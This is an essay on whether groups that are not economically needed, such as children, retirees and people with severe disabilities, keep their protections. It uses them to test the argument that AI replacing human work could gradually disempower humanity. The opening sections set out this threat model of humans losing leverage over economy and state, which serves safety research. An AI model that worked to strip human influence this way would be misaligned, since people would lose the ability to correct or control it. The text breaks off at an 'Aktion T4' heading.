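# Why people who are not needed keep their rights: children, retirees, people with severe disabilities, and the test of AI

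## Who the three groups are and what the question is

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that societal systems have served people largely because those systems needed people to take part.

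The argument rests on two kinds of tie between people and the systems they live under. Some are explicit, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Others are implicit. A factory owner who depends on workers needs them alive, fed and more or less willing, so he has a reason to keep them that way whatever he feels about them. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of tie to weaken once AI does the work and much of the thinking. They also expect the damage to spread, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and a changed culture then alters what people vote for and buy. People would eventually lose their influence, with no realistic way to regain it. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the point to governments, which would respond less to citizens whose support they no longer needed.

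Children, retirees and people with severe disabilities are counterexamples to the idea that people keep their rights only as long as somebody needs their work. A four-year-old, a retired bus driver of 85, and a man with a severe brain injury who needs two carers to get out of bed all do no work that anyone would pay for. In most rich countries they can still count on food, medical care and somewhere to live, often at public expense, and some of them could not explain the systems that pay for it. Commenters in online arguments about AI have made the same point about pensioners.

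The counterexample is weaker than it looks, though, because the participation claim is about whole populations. The four-year-old lives among adults, probably including her parents, whose work, taxes and votes other people do need. Her case shows that one person can keep her rights without anyone needing her work, but not that everybody could do so at once. Whether everybody could depends on what protects her. If her protection always rests on somebody's power, even indirectly, then her case fits the participation claim rather than refuting it. If it rests partly on shared morality or law that doesn't depend on power, that part might outlast the need for human work.

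Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a different objection to the claim in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. Society then drifts into disaster while hardly anyone fights back, which he finds sociologically implausible. He expects mobilisation, counter-mobilisation and perhaps serious conflict, some of it before the most powerful systems exist, because people will react in anticipation. This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios unfold, and if he is right, people may never lose their power. But organised resistance requires power, so we can learn little from his objection about how people who cannot resist would fare, and their situation is the one that matters here.

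### Four terms

Everyday speech uses the important words loosely, so they need fixing.

A person is *needed* if she contributes something now that others would miss and could not cheaply replace. The only plumber on a small island is needed. A plumber in a city with four hundred others is useful, but his customers could manage without him in particular. (They could not manage without plumbers, which is one reason why trade unions work.)

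*Leverage* is the ability to make others worse off by withholding something they need, such as work, taxes, votes, military service or obedience. Own leverage is leverage that people hold and use themselves, as train drivers do when they strike. Proxy leverage is leverage that someone else holds and uses on a person's behalf, as when a father tells his councillor that he will switch parties if the council closes his daughter's day centre.

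Being needed and having leverage often go together, but not always. Fruit pickers on temporary visas may be badly needed and still have very little leverage, if stopping work means losing the visa. A retired voter in a close constituency has leverage without being needed.

*Comprehension* means understanding the systems that determine one's fate well enough to notice harm and object to it. A pensioner who sees that this month's payment is forty pounds short and rings the pension office has comprehension in this sense, even if she doesn't know how the state finances pensions. The standard is deliberately low because almost nobody fully understands a modern tax system, yet people still notice when it hurts them.

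*Protection* is reliable access to life, safety, care and income that others could withdraw. A care home resident has protection if she gets dinner no matter which nurse is on shift or how long ago her son last visited.

The word "reliable" matters in that definition because a person can live comfortably on someone else's support for years and still be vulnerable when circumstances change. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from research on employment, gives two examples. Financially dependent spouses may find it hard to leave an unhappy marriage, and citizens of Gulf states who had long relied on government jobs became vulnerable when economic conditions shifted. Both groups had an income but little say over whether it would continue.

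People can be protected without having power, and a future with AI could leave them well protected but powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such a future, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lack any realistic means of restoring their influence. Handing over decisions is not enough, since people delegate all the time and keep ways of changing the rules or taking the authority back. A well-loved six-year-old has a great deal of protection and hardly any influence, but she will grow up. A whole population permanently in her position might live very well, but it would have no way of making sure that this continued.

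### How badly the groups fit

The counterexample is strongest for people who are not needed, have no leverage of their own and understand little. None of the three groups as a whole fits this description, and retirees fit it least.

Retirees vote at high rates. In the 2024 US presidential election, turnout was 74.7 percent among people aged 65 and over, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?*, and 65.3 percent among all voting-age citizens, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). USAFacts bases some of its figures on citizens and others on all residents, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable. If the figure for older voters includes non-citizens, their lead among citizens is larger. Older voters have enough influence that philosophers have debated taking their vote away. Van Parijs's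 *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* opens with a visiting professor in California in 1970 who had lost patience with conservative retirees and their influence over the state's university.

Many retirees also own homes or savings, and most understand their pensions at least as well as younger people understand their pay slips. But not every retiree is in this position. Alstott's *The New Inequality of Old Age* finds large and growing gaps among Americans over 65 in health, wealth, work and family. A retired lawyer with investments and a retired cleaner with only a state pension are in the same age group and both have a vote, but only the lawyer has much else to bargain with.

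Children look closer to the clean case, because they have no vote and little property, and the younger ones understand very little. But today's pupils will become nurses and taxpayers, so an adult who cares nothing for children could still support schools as an investment. This reason is unusually vulnerable to AI. If the economy of 2050 does not need human workers, the investment case for educating a child who will be 28 that year mostly disappears, and her care will have to depend on the other reasons for looking after her.

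Many disabled people work. Among Americans with disabilities aged 16 to 64, 38.1 percent had a job in February 2026, according to the Kessler Foundation (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026) gives a much lower figure for 2025, 22.8 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for people without a disability. Age explains part of the difference, because the Bureau's figure has no upper age limit and about half of the disabled people it covers are 65 or older.

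Others want work and don't get it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports an unemployment rate of 8.3 percent for disabled people in 2025 and 4.1 percent for everyone else. According to its *Unemployment rate for people with a disability rose to 8.3 percent* (2026), the rate for disabled people has been about double since 2014, except in 2020 (12.6 percent against 7.9). Official unemployment includes only people who are available for work and looking for it. So when the economy appears not to need a disabled person, she may have been offering her labour all along, and the reason sometimes lies with employers and workplaces. Disabled people also have leverage of their own, because they run organisations through which they lobby, sue and demonstrate.

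The table compares the groups and lists two smaller ones separately. Its entries are rough, and some people in every row don't fit them.

| Group | Work now | Votes | Wealth | Future usefulness to the economy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Little paid work for most; some still have jobs | Yes, with high turnout | Very unequal; many own homes or savings | Low | Full for most |
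| Children | None that the economy relies on | None until 16 or 18 in most countries | Little of their own | High, if the economy still needs workers when they grow up | Slight at first, then grows |
| People with disabilities, taken broadly | Many work; others seek work and do not find it | Yes for most | Unequal; fewer have earnings to save from | Varies as widely as the disabilities do | Full for many |
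| People with profound intellectual disability | None | Few can use a vote, whatever the law allows | Usually little; others manage it | None expected | Very limited |
| People with late dementia | None now; most worked earlier | Few can still use a vote | Sometimes substantial; others manage it | None expected | Very limited |

Only the groups in the last two rows come close to what the counterexample requires. People with profound intellectual disability need help with nearly everything throughout their lives and usually have little or no speech. People in late dementia have lost most of their memory and language and are similarly dependent on others. Both groups have likes and dislikes, and show pleasure, distress and attachment to particular people. But they cannot find out that a ministry has cut the budget for their care, or threaten anyone over it.

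None of the percentages above describes these people, who matter most to the argument. The Census Bureau's voting survey excludes anyone living in an institution, such as a nursing home, and the employment figures group all disabilities together.

Most people with late dementia worked, paid taxes and raised families, and any healthy adult can imagine ending up like them. A healthy adult is past any risk of being born with a profound intellectual disability, although she may have a child who is. If a society looks after both groups equally well, gratitude for past work and fear for one's own old age cannot fully explain why.

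Societies do not treat everyone outside the workforce alike. Infometrics (2019), a New Zealand consultancy, pointed out that the country then paid less to people whose disability kept them permanently out of work than to retirees. It argued that disabled people should get at least as much, since they have so little opportunity to earn a living. The economy needed neither group's work, so being needed cannot explain the gap. Retirees' political leverage could explain it, because they are numerous and vote, and so could a widespread feeling that they have earned their pensions. Retirees had both advantages, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

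### What might be doing the protecting

There are five candidate mechanisms.

1. Own leverage: the protected people have votes, money or organisations themselves, and ignoring them costs somebody something.
2. Proxy leverage: parents, relatives and allies use their leverage for people who have none.
3. Expected need: working adults pay for the old, the sick and the disabled because they expect to be old, sick or disabled one day.
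4. Moral norms: people share rules about who ought to get help, and follow them partly because they think the rules right and partly because others expect it.
5. Law: courts, officials and guardians enforce entitlements, which are benefits that the law obliges someone to provide to everyone who meets stated conditions.

Kulveit and colleagues could accept own leverage and proxy leverage without changing their view, since in both cases somebody has something to withhold. Expected need fits their view less well, but it still appeals to the self-interest of the people who currently pay. The disagreement is over whether norms and law protect anyone by themselves or only pass on the leverage of whoever backs them.

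One way to put this is to ask whether norms are an independent variable, meaning that they change how well a group is protected even when all leverage, both the group's own and that of its proxies, stays the same. People who argue about this tend to confuse that claim with two others, so some notation helps to distinguish them. Let *P* be how well a group is protected, *L* all the leverage behind it and *N* the strength of the norm in its favour, so that *P* = *f*(*L*, *N*).

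The claim about *effect* is that a group's protection changes when norms (*N*) change while its leverage (*L*) stays the same. This claim concerns the present, and researchers can test it by comparing places where a group has similar leverage but faces different norms.

The claim about *origin* is that the norm arose when *L* was zero, so nobody had to force others to accept it or bargain for it.

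The claim about *persistence* is that *N* would stay high if *L* fell to zero and remained there. Leverage may help sustain norms over time. *N* next year depends on *N* this year and perhaps also on *L* this year. If it does depend on *L*, a norm can have a large effect today but fail to last without leverage.

An invented case shows the difference between a norm's effect and its persistence. Elm House and Oak House are care homes with the same fees and the same inspector, and their residents have late dementia and no living relatives. At Elm House, the night staff turn bedridden residents every few hours to prevent pressure sores. Nobody checks at three in the morning, but the staff do it because they think it right and would be ashamed if a colleague caught them skipping it. At Oak House, the staff have no such habit, and the residents get more sores. Residents have equal leverage in the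 two homes, so the difference in their care is an effect of the norm.

Now suppose that the owner of Elm House finds a cheaper way to run the night shift and no longer needs those staff, and that no voter, union or inspector can stop him from letting them go. He does so, and the turning stops that week. The norm had protected the residents every night, beyond what their own leverage secured. But it still depended on the staff's leverage, because the home could not run without the people who believed in the norm.

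Why a norm began also doesn't tell us why it lasts. A government might start paying pensions to old soldiers because it is afraid of them, and still be paying the last few at ninety, when they frighten nobody. The norm has then outlasted the soldiers' leverage, but it still has some leverage behind it, because the taxpayers who approve of the pensions can vote.

A norm without backing can also fade slowly or quickly. To take two made-up rates, a norm that loses a tenth of its strength each generation still has about half of it after seven generations (0.9 to the seventh power is 0.48), while one that loses a tenth each year is down to about half in seven years. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who depends on the norm.

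Some evidence suggests that norms about work change with economic conditions. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* reports that losing a job causes less distress where regional unemployment is high, and suggests that the stigma of not working might shift if AI displaced people on a large scale. It expects the belief in a moral duty to work to persist in the near term. The finding about distress concerns how unemployed people feel, not how others treat them, and norms that change with circumstances could become either harsher or more lenient toward people who don't work.

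No society has yet existed in which all humans lacked leverage, so nobody has directly observed whether people would keep their rights in one. The available evidence comes from groups that had little leverage, or lost it, while the people around them kept theirs.

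## Retirees' own power: votes, organisations and savings

Retired people have no work to withhold in a strike, but they can withhold their votes, which politicians need much as factory owners need labour. Many retirees also belong to organisations that can send legislators large numbers of letters, and some have enough savings to buy what the state won't provide. Each retiree has at most one vote, so votes are spread more evenly than memberships or savings.

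### What a vote is worth to a politician

Economists often describe the link between votes and public spending with a *probabilistic voting model*. Two candidates compete by promising benefits. Each voter weighs the promises but also has a private leaning towards one of the candidates. The candidates can't see anybody's leaning and know only how leanings vary within each group, so they can estimate how many votes a promise will win but not whose. A group's weight in their calculations is

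*w* = *n* × *t* × *s*

where *n* is the number of people in the group, *t* is the share of them who vote, and *s* is the share of those voters who would switch sides for a promise of a given size.

Take an invented country in which a party is thinking of promising one group £500 a head.

| Group | People | Turnout | Voters who would switch | Votes won | Cost | Votes won per £1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
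| Retirees | 10 million | 75% | 20% | 1.5 million | £5 billion | 300,000 |
| Children | 10 million | 0% | None | 0 | £5 billion | 0 |
| Working-age adults | 30 million | 60% | 10% | 1.8 million | £15 billion | 120,000 |

Working-age adults have the most weight in total, but they are expensive to please, so the party does best to start with the retirees. It won't spend the whole budget on them, because a second £500 impresses people less than the first, and at some point the same money would win more votes among working-age adults.

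In this simple version, halving the number of retirees would halve both the votes the promise wins and its cost. What each retiree gets therefore depends less on the size of the group than on turnout and readiness to switch parties. If only 2 percent of the retired voters would switch, £1 billion would win 30,000 votes, and the party could safely neglect them however reliably they voted.

The same calculation gives the children nothing, although there are as many of them as there are retirees. No real government gives children nothing. Parents may vote with their children in mind, or politicians and voters may care about children for reasons unrelated to winning elections. Either way, the model omits a motive that matters a great deal to people who can't vote.

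In the 2024 US presidential election, turnout alone would have given an older citizen only about a seventh more weight than the average citizen. If votes explain why governments treat retirees so much better than other people without jobs, most of the explanation has to come from *s*.

### Why retirees vote on one issue

Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, argue that retirement itself makes pensions matter more to how people vote. A 45-year-old doctor may have opinions about pensions, but she also cares about doctors' pay and has only one vote. She might still vote for a candidate who is bad on pensions but good on pay. Once she retires, she no longer has to worry about doctors' pay, so a candidate who threatens her pension has much less to offer her in return.

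Their model divides people by two ages and two occupations into four groups of equal size. Before the election, the groups campaign to persuade everyone else that some people ought to work less. Candidates then compete by offering taxes and transfers to each group. The young end up paying for transfers to the old, and taxes on earnings push older people to stop working. Retirement makes people more single-minded about pensions, so their votes produce larger pensions, which lead more people to retire.

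This would explain an odd feature of pension systems. In 55 of the 73 countries for which Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin had the relevant information for 1995, the rules encouraged older people to stop working. Yet 89 percent of countries largely ignored investment income when they calculated a pension. In the United States at the time, a pensioner in his late sixties could lose part of his pension by taking a job, but not by earning investment income, however large. A government that only wanted to relieve poverty would have little reason to design a pension that way.

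Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin's *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* found some direct evidence, in surveys of political participation from several countries, that the old were more single-minded. In the United States, *Fortune* magazine polled 329 Washington insiders on the influence of lobbies. They ranked AARP, the main organisation for older Americans, first in three successive rankings and second in the next. *Fortune* attributed the slip to AARP's admitting anyone over 50, because its younger members wanted changes to Social Security (the American public pension) that retirees opposed. The magazine's 2001 list of 87 lobbies included 48 for particular kinds of worker and only two for the elderly. A ranking by reputation is weak evidence of power, but this one fits the idea that retirees gain by concentrating on very few issues.

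Money seems to contribute less to this influence than one might guess. Three of the four lobbying techniques that the insiders rated lowest involved spending money. They gave their highest ratings to local allies and to large numbers of calls and letters, which retirees have time for.

Savings protect retirees individually. A retired woman with £400,000 in the bank can move to a better care home and take her fees with her, so the manager of her current home has a reason to listen when she complains. She can do this without a majority of voters on her side, but she still depends partly on the state, because she needs a bank that honours deposits and courts that enforce her ownership. The people who most need savings are also the least likely to have them. In 1992 the poorest two fifths of older Americans got more than 80 percent of their income from Social Security, while the richest fifth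 got 18 percent (Campbell, 2002, *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*). Most poor retirees therefore have to rely on politics for any leverage.

### Pensions that produce voters

In the 1950s, older Americans took part in politics less than younger people did, and Social Security paid modest benefits to only some of them. Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) argues that the growth of Social Security helped make older people the active voters who now defend it. Political scientists call this *policy feedback*, in which a policy changes the politics that later shape it.

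The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell describes three ways in which Social Security made older Americans more politically active. A steady income and free time made it easier for them to take part in politics. Depending on a government cheque gave them a reason to follow what the government was doing. And by using age to decide who got a pension, the state turned a scattered population into a group with a shared interest, which parties and lobbies could mobilise. Campbell (2012) recounts in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* that by the early 1980s older Americans had overtaken younger ones in voting, giving to campaigns and contacting officials. When the Reagan administration tried in 1981 to cut benefits for early retirees and delay increases for inflation, older Americans sent Congress a surge of letters, and the proposals soon failed.

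Campbell's best evidence comes from poorer retirees. Political activity nearly always rises with income, but she found the reverse on Social Security. Retirees with low incomes were more likely than rich ones to write to an official about the programme, and to vote or give money with it in mind. Dependence on the pension can explain this pattern, which general enthusiasm for politics can't.

Government payments don't always have this effect. American welfare recipients take part in politics even less than their incomes and education would predict, and Campbell partly blames caseworkers who ask intrusive questions and seem free to grant or refuse help. If she is right, the way a state runs a benefit can make recipients less politically active.

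Still, many other things changed for older Americans after the 1950s, so it is hard to tell how much of their new activity came from the pension. Ternullo (2022), in *The Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, tests the causal claim more directly with Old-Age Assistance, a programme that paid destitute older people and expanded from 1936. States differed in how much they paid and how many people they covered. Ternullo compared changes in turnout between 1932 and 1940 across more and less generous states, and across counties with many and few older residents. An average rise in payments per recipient increased turnout in the counties with many older residents by 0.93 percentage points. Extending payments to more people had no such effect.

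So giving older people money does seem to get more of them to vote, though not in very large numbers. It did so even though applicants for Old-Age Assistance faced the kind of scrutiny that Campbell blames for discouraging welfare recipients. A government that pays pensions may also strengthen people who will vote against it. Franklin Roosevelt lost votes in Republican-leaning counties with many older residents, because the programme helped older Republicans get to the polls.

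Some of this leverage existed before the pension. Clubs of older Americans and labour unions campaigned for federal help in the years before the Social Security Act of 1935. Their campaigns helped to produce the pension, which then led to much more organised pressure.

Older people also don't always use the power they have. Bramlett, in *The Unique Political Attitudes and Behaviors of Individuals in Aged Communities*, found that older Americans who lived mainly among their peers were well equipped for politics but tended to withdraw from it. Their younger neighbours supported the programmes they relied on, so they may rarely have faced a threat worth fighting. Politicians may have left these older people alone because they knew a threat would provoke them to act. But their younger neighbours' support could also have protected them even if they had no leverage of their own, and it is hard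 to tell the two explanations apart from the outside.

### The old and the young

If votes protect people, older people should do better than children, who cannot vote. The demographer Samuel Preston's 1984 paper *Children and the Elderly: Divergent Paths for America's Dependents* argued that this was happening in the United States. Preston found that each older person was getting more help and each child less, even though the number of older people had been rising and the number of children falling. Around 1970 poverty was more common among older people than among children, but by the early 1980s it was less common. Part of his explanation was that older people vote in their own interest, and younger adults also vote to protect them, with their parents and their own old age in mind.

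The gap has since narrowed. Fineman (2012) notes in *"Elderly" as Vulnerable* that older Americans were the poorest age group in 1935 but had the lowest official poverty rate by the time she wrote. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Who Experiences Poverty?* gives more recent official rates by age.

| US poverty rate | Under 18 | 18 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, as Fineman cited it in 2012 | 22% | 14% | 9% |
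| Alternative measure, as Fineman cited it in 2012 | 15% | 13% | 14% |
| Official, 2024 (Institute for Research on Poverty) | 14.3% | 9.6% | 9.9% |

The official poverty rate for children fell considerably between the two figures, although children still could not vote, while the rate for older people hardly changed. The earlier figures date from shortly after the 2008 recession, when many parents had lost work, so some of the improvement probably came from a better job market. Among all Americans, official poverty fell to 10.2 percent in 2025, according to APR's *Family income rose and poverty fell in 2025* (2026).

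The alternative measure in the middle row includes food stamps and similar help, which lowers child poverty, and takes account of medical bills, which raises poverty among older people. Most of the gap then disappears. The official measure makes the state look more generous to older people than it is, partly because the state helps them mainly with cash and helps poor children more often in other forms. The Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States* reported that poverty on the alternative measure rose among people aged 65 and over in 2024. Recent figures on this measure need some care, because in July 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it would re-release its estimates for 2019 to 2024 after the Bureau of Labor Statistics found errors in the underlying poverty thresholds.

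Government spending differs more between old and young than poverty rates do. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin calculated that American governments at all levels spent more than $21,000 on each person aged 65 or over in 1996 and less than $4,000 on each person under 25. Their figure for the young covers only education and training, so it leaves out children's medical care and cash help for families. In OECD countries, governments now spend on average roughly 8 percent of GDP on public pensions and a little over 2 percent on family benefits. Including spending on schools, which the family benefits figure leaves out, narrows the gap considerably.

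Some of that gap would exist even if nobody voted. Most children live with adults who earn, and most 80-year-olds do not, so an older person needs more cash from the state to reach the same standard of living. Older people also need more medical care. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin instead use growth in spending over time to infer that older Americans had become more powerful. Between 1950 and 1996, federal spending on people aged 65 and over rose about sevenfold as a share of GDP, while their share of the population rose by a factor of 1.6. Yet they also report that pensions for Union Army veterans took 1.2 percent of national income in 1893 for 1.5 percent of the population. Relative to the number of people supported, that was slightly more than all American governments spent on the elderly in 1996. The state could therefore be generous to a favoured group of former soldiers long before AARP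 existed.

### The winter fuel payment

A recent British case shows retirees' influence more clearly, because the government cut a benefit and then partly gave it back. Nearly all pensioners used to receive the winter fuel payment, £200 or £300 a year per household towards heating. In July 2024, a few weeks after Labour won a large majority, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, restricted it in England and Wales to pensioners who received pension credit or certain other means-tested benefits. About ten million people lost it. In May 2025 Labour did badly in English local elections, and many of its politicians blamed the cut. In June the government restored the payment to pensioners with incomes of £35,000 or less, about nine million people.

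The sum was small, but voters could easily notice the loss and blame it on one minister. The voting model predicts the most switching under those conditions. Fear of losing votes was apparently enough, even though the next general election didn't have to take place until 2029.

Two details are harder to explain by votes alone. First, pensioners' leverage did not stop the government from making the cut, perhaps because relatively few older people had voted Labour. Second, the pensioners who did not get their payment back were the better-off, who tend to vote at higher rates than poorer people and have the most savings. They also had the weakest claim to need help with heating. Charities and many people of working age had objected that the original cut would leave poor pensioners cold, and a government responding only to that objection would have drawn the new line in much the same place. Ministers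 probably had to reconsider because of pensioners' votes, but ideas about need helped to determine who got the payment back.

### Pensions where votes don't count

The strongest evidence against the electoral account comes from a paper co-written by two of the economists who helped develop it. *Social Security and Democracy*, by Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, compared public pensions in democracies and non-democracies with similar economies and populations. Democracy made little difference to the size of pension budgets. If anything, democracies spent slightly less of their GDP on pensions and increased spending a little more slowly.

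Undemocratic governments have also introduced and expanded public pensions. Mulligan (2005), in *Political and Economic Forces Sustaining Social Security*, lists early programmes under the German emperor in the 1880s, Lenin in 1922 and Perón in 1946, as well as in democracies such as Britain (1908) and Sweden (1913). He and his co-authors also followed nine countries in southern Europe and South America between 1960 and 1990, most of which had gone through extreme political change. In seven of them, gaining or losing democracy made no noticeable difference to pensions relative to those of their neighbours. The exceptions were Greece and Chile. In Greece, spending grew slowly under the military regime of 1967 to 1974, as expected if democracy raises pensions. In Chile, however, most of the growth in spending between 1925 and 1980 came under undemocratic governments, and payroll taxes reached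 extremely high levels under Pinochet.

These findings rule out the view that retirees have pensions only because they can vote, but votes may still matter where elections are real. In the voting model, a group's share depends on its weight relative to other groups. When a dictator abolishes elections, workers lose their votes along with retirees, so the comparison can't show what would happen if only older people lost theirs. Testing that would require a country to take the vote away from people over 70 and leave everything else unchanged, and no country has tried it.

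Pensions are also hard to dismantle under any kind of government. Campbell (2012), in *Policy Makes Politics*, describes what the political scientist Paul Pierson called the "double payment" problem. In most systems, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. If a government switched to having workers save for their own pensions, one generation would have to pay twice, for its parents' pensions and its own. A new regime that inherits such a system may keep it because replacing it is so expensive. This helps explain why pensions survive a coup, but it doesn't explain why emperors and dictators started them.

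Total spending is also a poor measure of how reliable pensions are. Two countries can each spend 7 percent of GDP on pensions while only one lets officials stop a critic's payments. Pensioners in that country have an income but little protection against losing it.

Rulers who don't face elections still need workers who turn up and soldiers who obey, and a promise of security in old age may help with both. This need gives people leverage before they retire, and their adult children may still have some afterwards. Among the undemocratic founders on Mulligan's list, Kuwait, which began its programme in 1976, relied least on its citizens' work because oil paid for most of its government, but the ruling family still wanted their loyalty.

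## Power used on their behalf by parents, relatives and allies

Unlike retirees, who can fight for their own pensions, a four-year-old needs somebody with power to fight for her nursery place.

A father who threatens to vote against his councillor can save his daughter's day centre from closure only if several conditions hold. He has to care what happens to her. He has to find out about the closure, preferably while the council can still change its mind. He needs something the councillor wants, in this case a vote. And the councillor has to worry more about losing that vote, and any others the father can sway, than about the cost of keeping the centre open.

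A father may be rich and well connected, but his power is no use to his daughter if he doesn't care about her and never visits. If he wants to be rid of her, having him can be worse than having no father, because officials tend to take a parent's word for what a child needs.

A father who cares about his daughter can't stop harm he doesn't notice. If she has a profound intellectual disability, she can't tell him that the staff at her institution left her in bed all day. He has to work it out from a sore or a change in her mood, and if she lives three hours away he gets few chances. An institution with something to hide therefore has a reason to discourage visits.

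A father may notice that his daughter is being mistreated but have nothing to withhold from the official responsible, perhaps because he is a foreign worker without a vote. He can only plead, and his daughter depends on the official's conscience. Any protection she gets then comes from a norm the official follows, not from her father's leverage.

Relatives may have some leverage but too little. If closing a centre saves a council £400,000 a year and twelve families use it, their two dozen votes won't worry a councillor with a majority of 900. The families need allies, such as a local newspaper or parents who fear their own centre will be next, or they can go to court, where a single family may be enough to challenge the closure.

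A woman with a lifelong disability may outlive her parents by thirty years, and during those years she depends on siblings, if she has any, or on a court-appointed guardian.

### American women get the vote

The ideal test of power used on a group's behalf would give more of it to the people who care about the group and change nothing about the group itself. American states came close to this when they gave women the vote, one state after another. Children still couldn't vote, but many of the adults who looked after them now could.

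Wyoming was the first to give women the vote, in 1869, while it was still a territory. By the time the Nineteenth Amendment did so nationally in 1920, 29 of the 48 states had passed some kind of suffrage law. Twelve others had neither passed such a law nor approved the amendment, but still had to accept women's suffrage.

Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used the different dates to estimate what the vote did for children. The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that child deaths fall from 1,000 to 800 in a state that has just given women the vote, and from 1,000 to 900 over the same years in a state that has not. The method credits the law with the extra 100. In the version that Miller set out in an early draft, *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*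 (2006), the core of the equation is

ln(*d*) = *βv* + state effect + year effect + state trend + error

where *d* is the number of deaths in an age group in a particular state and year, and *v* is 1 if women there could vote and 0 if they could not. The state effect removes permanent differences between, say, Ohio and Georgia. The year effect removes anything that happened everywhere at once, and the trend allows each state to have been improving at its own steady pace. What remains is *β*, which measures any sudden break when women got the vote. A *β* of −0.10 would mean about 10 percent fewer deaths.

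Miller found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. According to the draft, this was nearly a tenth of the total fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930. Deaths fell among boys and girls aged one to nineteen, but not among adults or babies under one. Deaths from diphtheria fell by 24 percent, from meningitis by 23 percent, and from diarrhoea in children under two by 11 percent, although the estimates for diphtheria and diarrhoea are statistically weaker.

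Cleaner homes could help to prevent these diseases. Bacteriologists had recently shown why boiling milk and washing hands helped, and local governments began paying for people to explain this door to door. Miller found large, sudden increases in local spending on public health after suffrage. *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education* (Kose, Kuka and Shenhav, 2018) summarises earlier estimates as increases of up to 36 percent for health and up to 24 percent for social programmes. But the budget categories are broad. The state spending that rose by 24 percent in Miller's draft covered charities, hospitals and prisons as well as health boards, so we can't tell how much of it was spent on children.

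Miller found little evidence that growing concern for children explained both women's suffrage and the fall in child mortality. Child mortality was not already falling unusually fast just before the suffrage laws passed, and the dates of the laws had no clear relation to literacy, wages or other reforms of the period. The fall in mortality was also no smaller in the twelve states that had women's suffrage imposed on them, where one would least expect local norms to have changed.

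Those checks are good but not conclusive. In 1900 only ten states kept death records that the Census Bureau considered adequate, and all 48 did so only from 1933. After 1920 women could vote in every state, which left none for comparison. Twelve states are also rather few for detecting a difference. And deaths fell in the same year as the law, which seems fast for a campaign that had to win a budget, hire nurses and change how people handled milk.

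Politicians might have acted quickly because they expected women to base their votes on these matters. Kose and colleagues found some evidence for this in the US Senate. After suffrage, newly elected senators voted for more progressive bills, and senators already in office became less likely to vote against them. The sitting senators were probably responding to the new voters, although they may have happened to change their minds about children's health at the same time.

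Women's clubs had campaigned for child health for decades before women won the vote, and Congress set up a federal Children's Bureau in 1912, when most American women still could not vote. So women achieved something for children through moral pressure before suffrage, though they achieved a good deal more once they could vote.

### When the threat wears off

The greatest national success of women's votes for children was the Sheppard-Towner Act of 1921, which gave the Children's Bureau more than $1 million a year to improve the health of mothers and babies. Historians have attributed the act largely to politicians' fear that women would vote against its opponents. Over the next seven years the programme's staff visited more than three million homes. *Saving Babies* attributes 9 to 21 percent of the fall in infant mortality over that period to the programme, and reports that home visits by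 nurses saved more babies than classes did.

Congress repealed the programme in 1929. Moehling and Thomasson (2012), in *The Political Economy of Saving Mothers and Babies*, found that the timing of women's suffrage had affected how states took part in the programme, but that the effect was short-lived and did not influence public health spending after the repeal. The states that continued the work were mostly those that had spent heavily on public health before the programme began. The effect probably faded because women turned out not to vote as a bloc. In 1921 nobody knew how they would vote, but by 1929 politicians had several elections to go on. If so, proxies can lose leverage even when they keep their votes and care as much as before, because officials no longer expect to lose votes by ignoring them.

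Mothers who voted on children's behalf were also thinking of their own children. In the South, poll taxes, literacy tests and the threat of violence kept most Black women from voting, so suffrage there mainly gave power to white mothers. *Municipal Housekeeping* credits the Nineteenth Amendment with up to a third of the rise in school spending between 1920 and 1940, but reports that white schools gained far more than Black ones. Kose and colleagues estimate that when local school spending in the South rose by 10 percent, spending on Black schools rose by only 5.2 to 6.3 percent.

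Kose and colleagues found that Black children still benefited, with those who grew up entirely under women's suffrage gaining about 0.9 more years of schooling, nearly as much as the one year that white Southern children gained. Extra money probably made more difference in schools that had so little to begin with. But unlike other children, Black children in the South did not go on to earn more. They shared in gains that other children's mothers had won, and few voters could complain on their behalf when their share was small.

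Studies of other periods partly support the link between women's power and children's health. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, found that in Brazil between 2000 and 2015, fewer children under five died where voters elected women as mayors or in larger numbers to legislatures. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Maternal Mortality and Women's Political Voice*, studied the arrival of the first antibiotics in the United States in 1937. Six years later, maternal deaths had fallen by a further 15 percent in states where women had gained the vote early, compared with other states. Child deaths from pneumonia, which the same drugs could treat, fell no faster in those states. By then, a longer history of women voting seems to have helped women more than children.

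### Aktion T4

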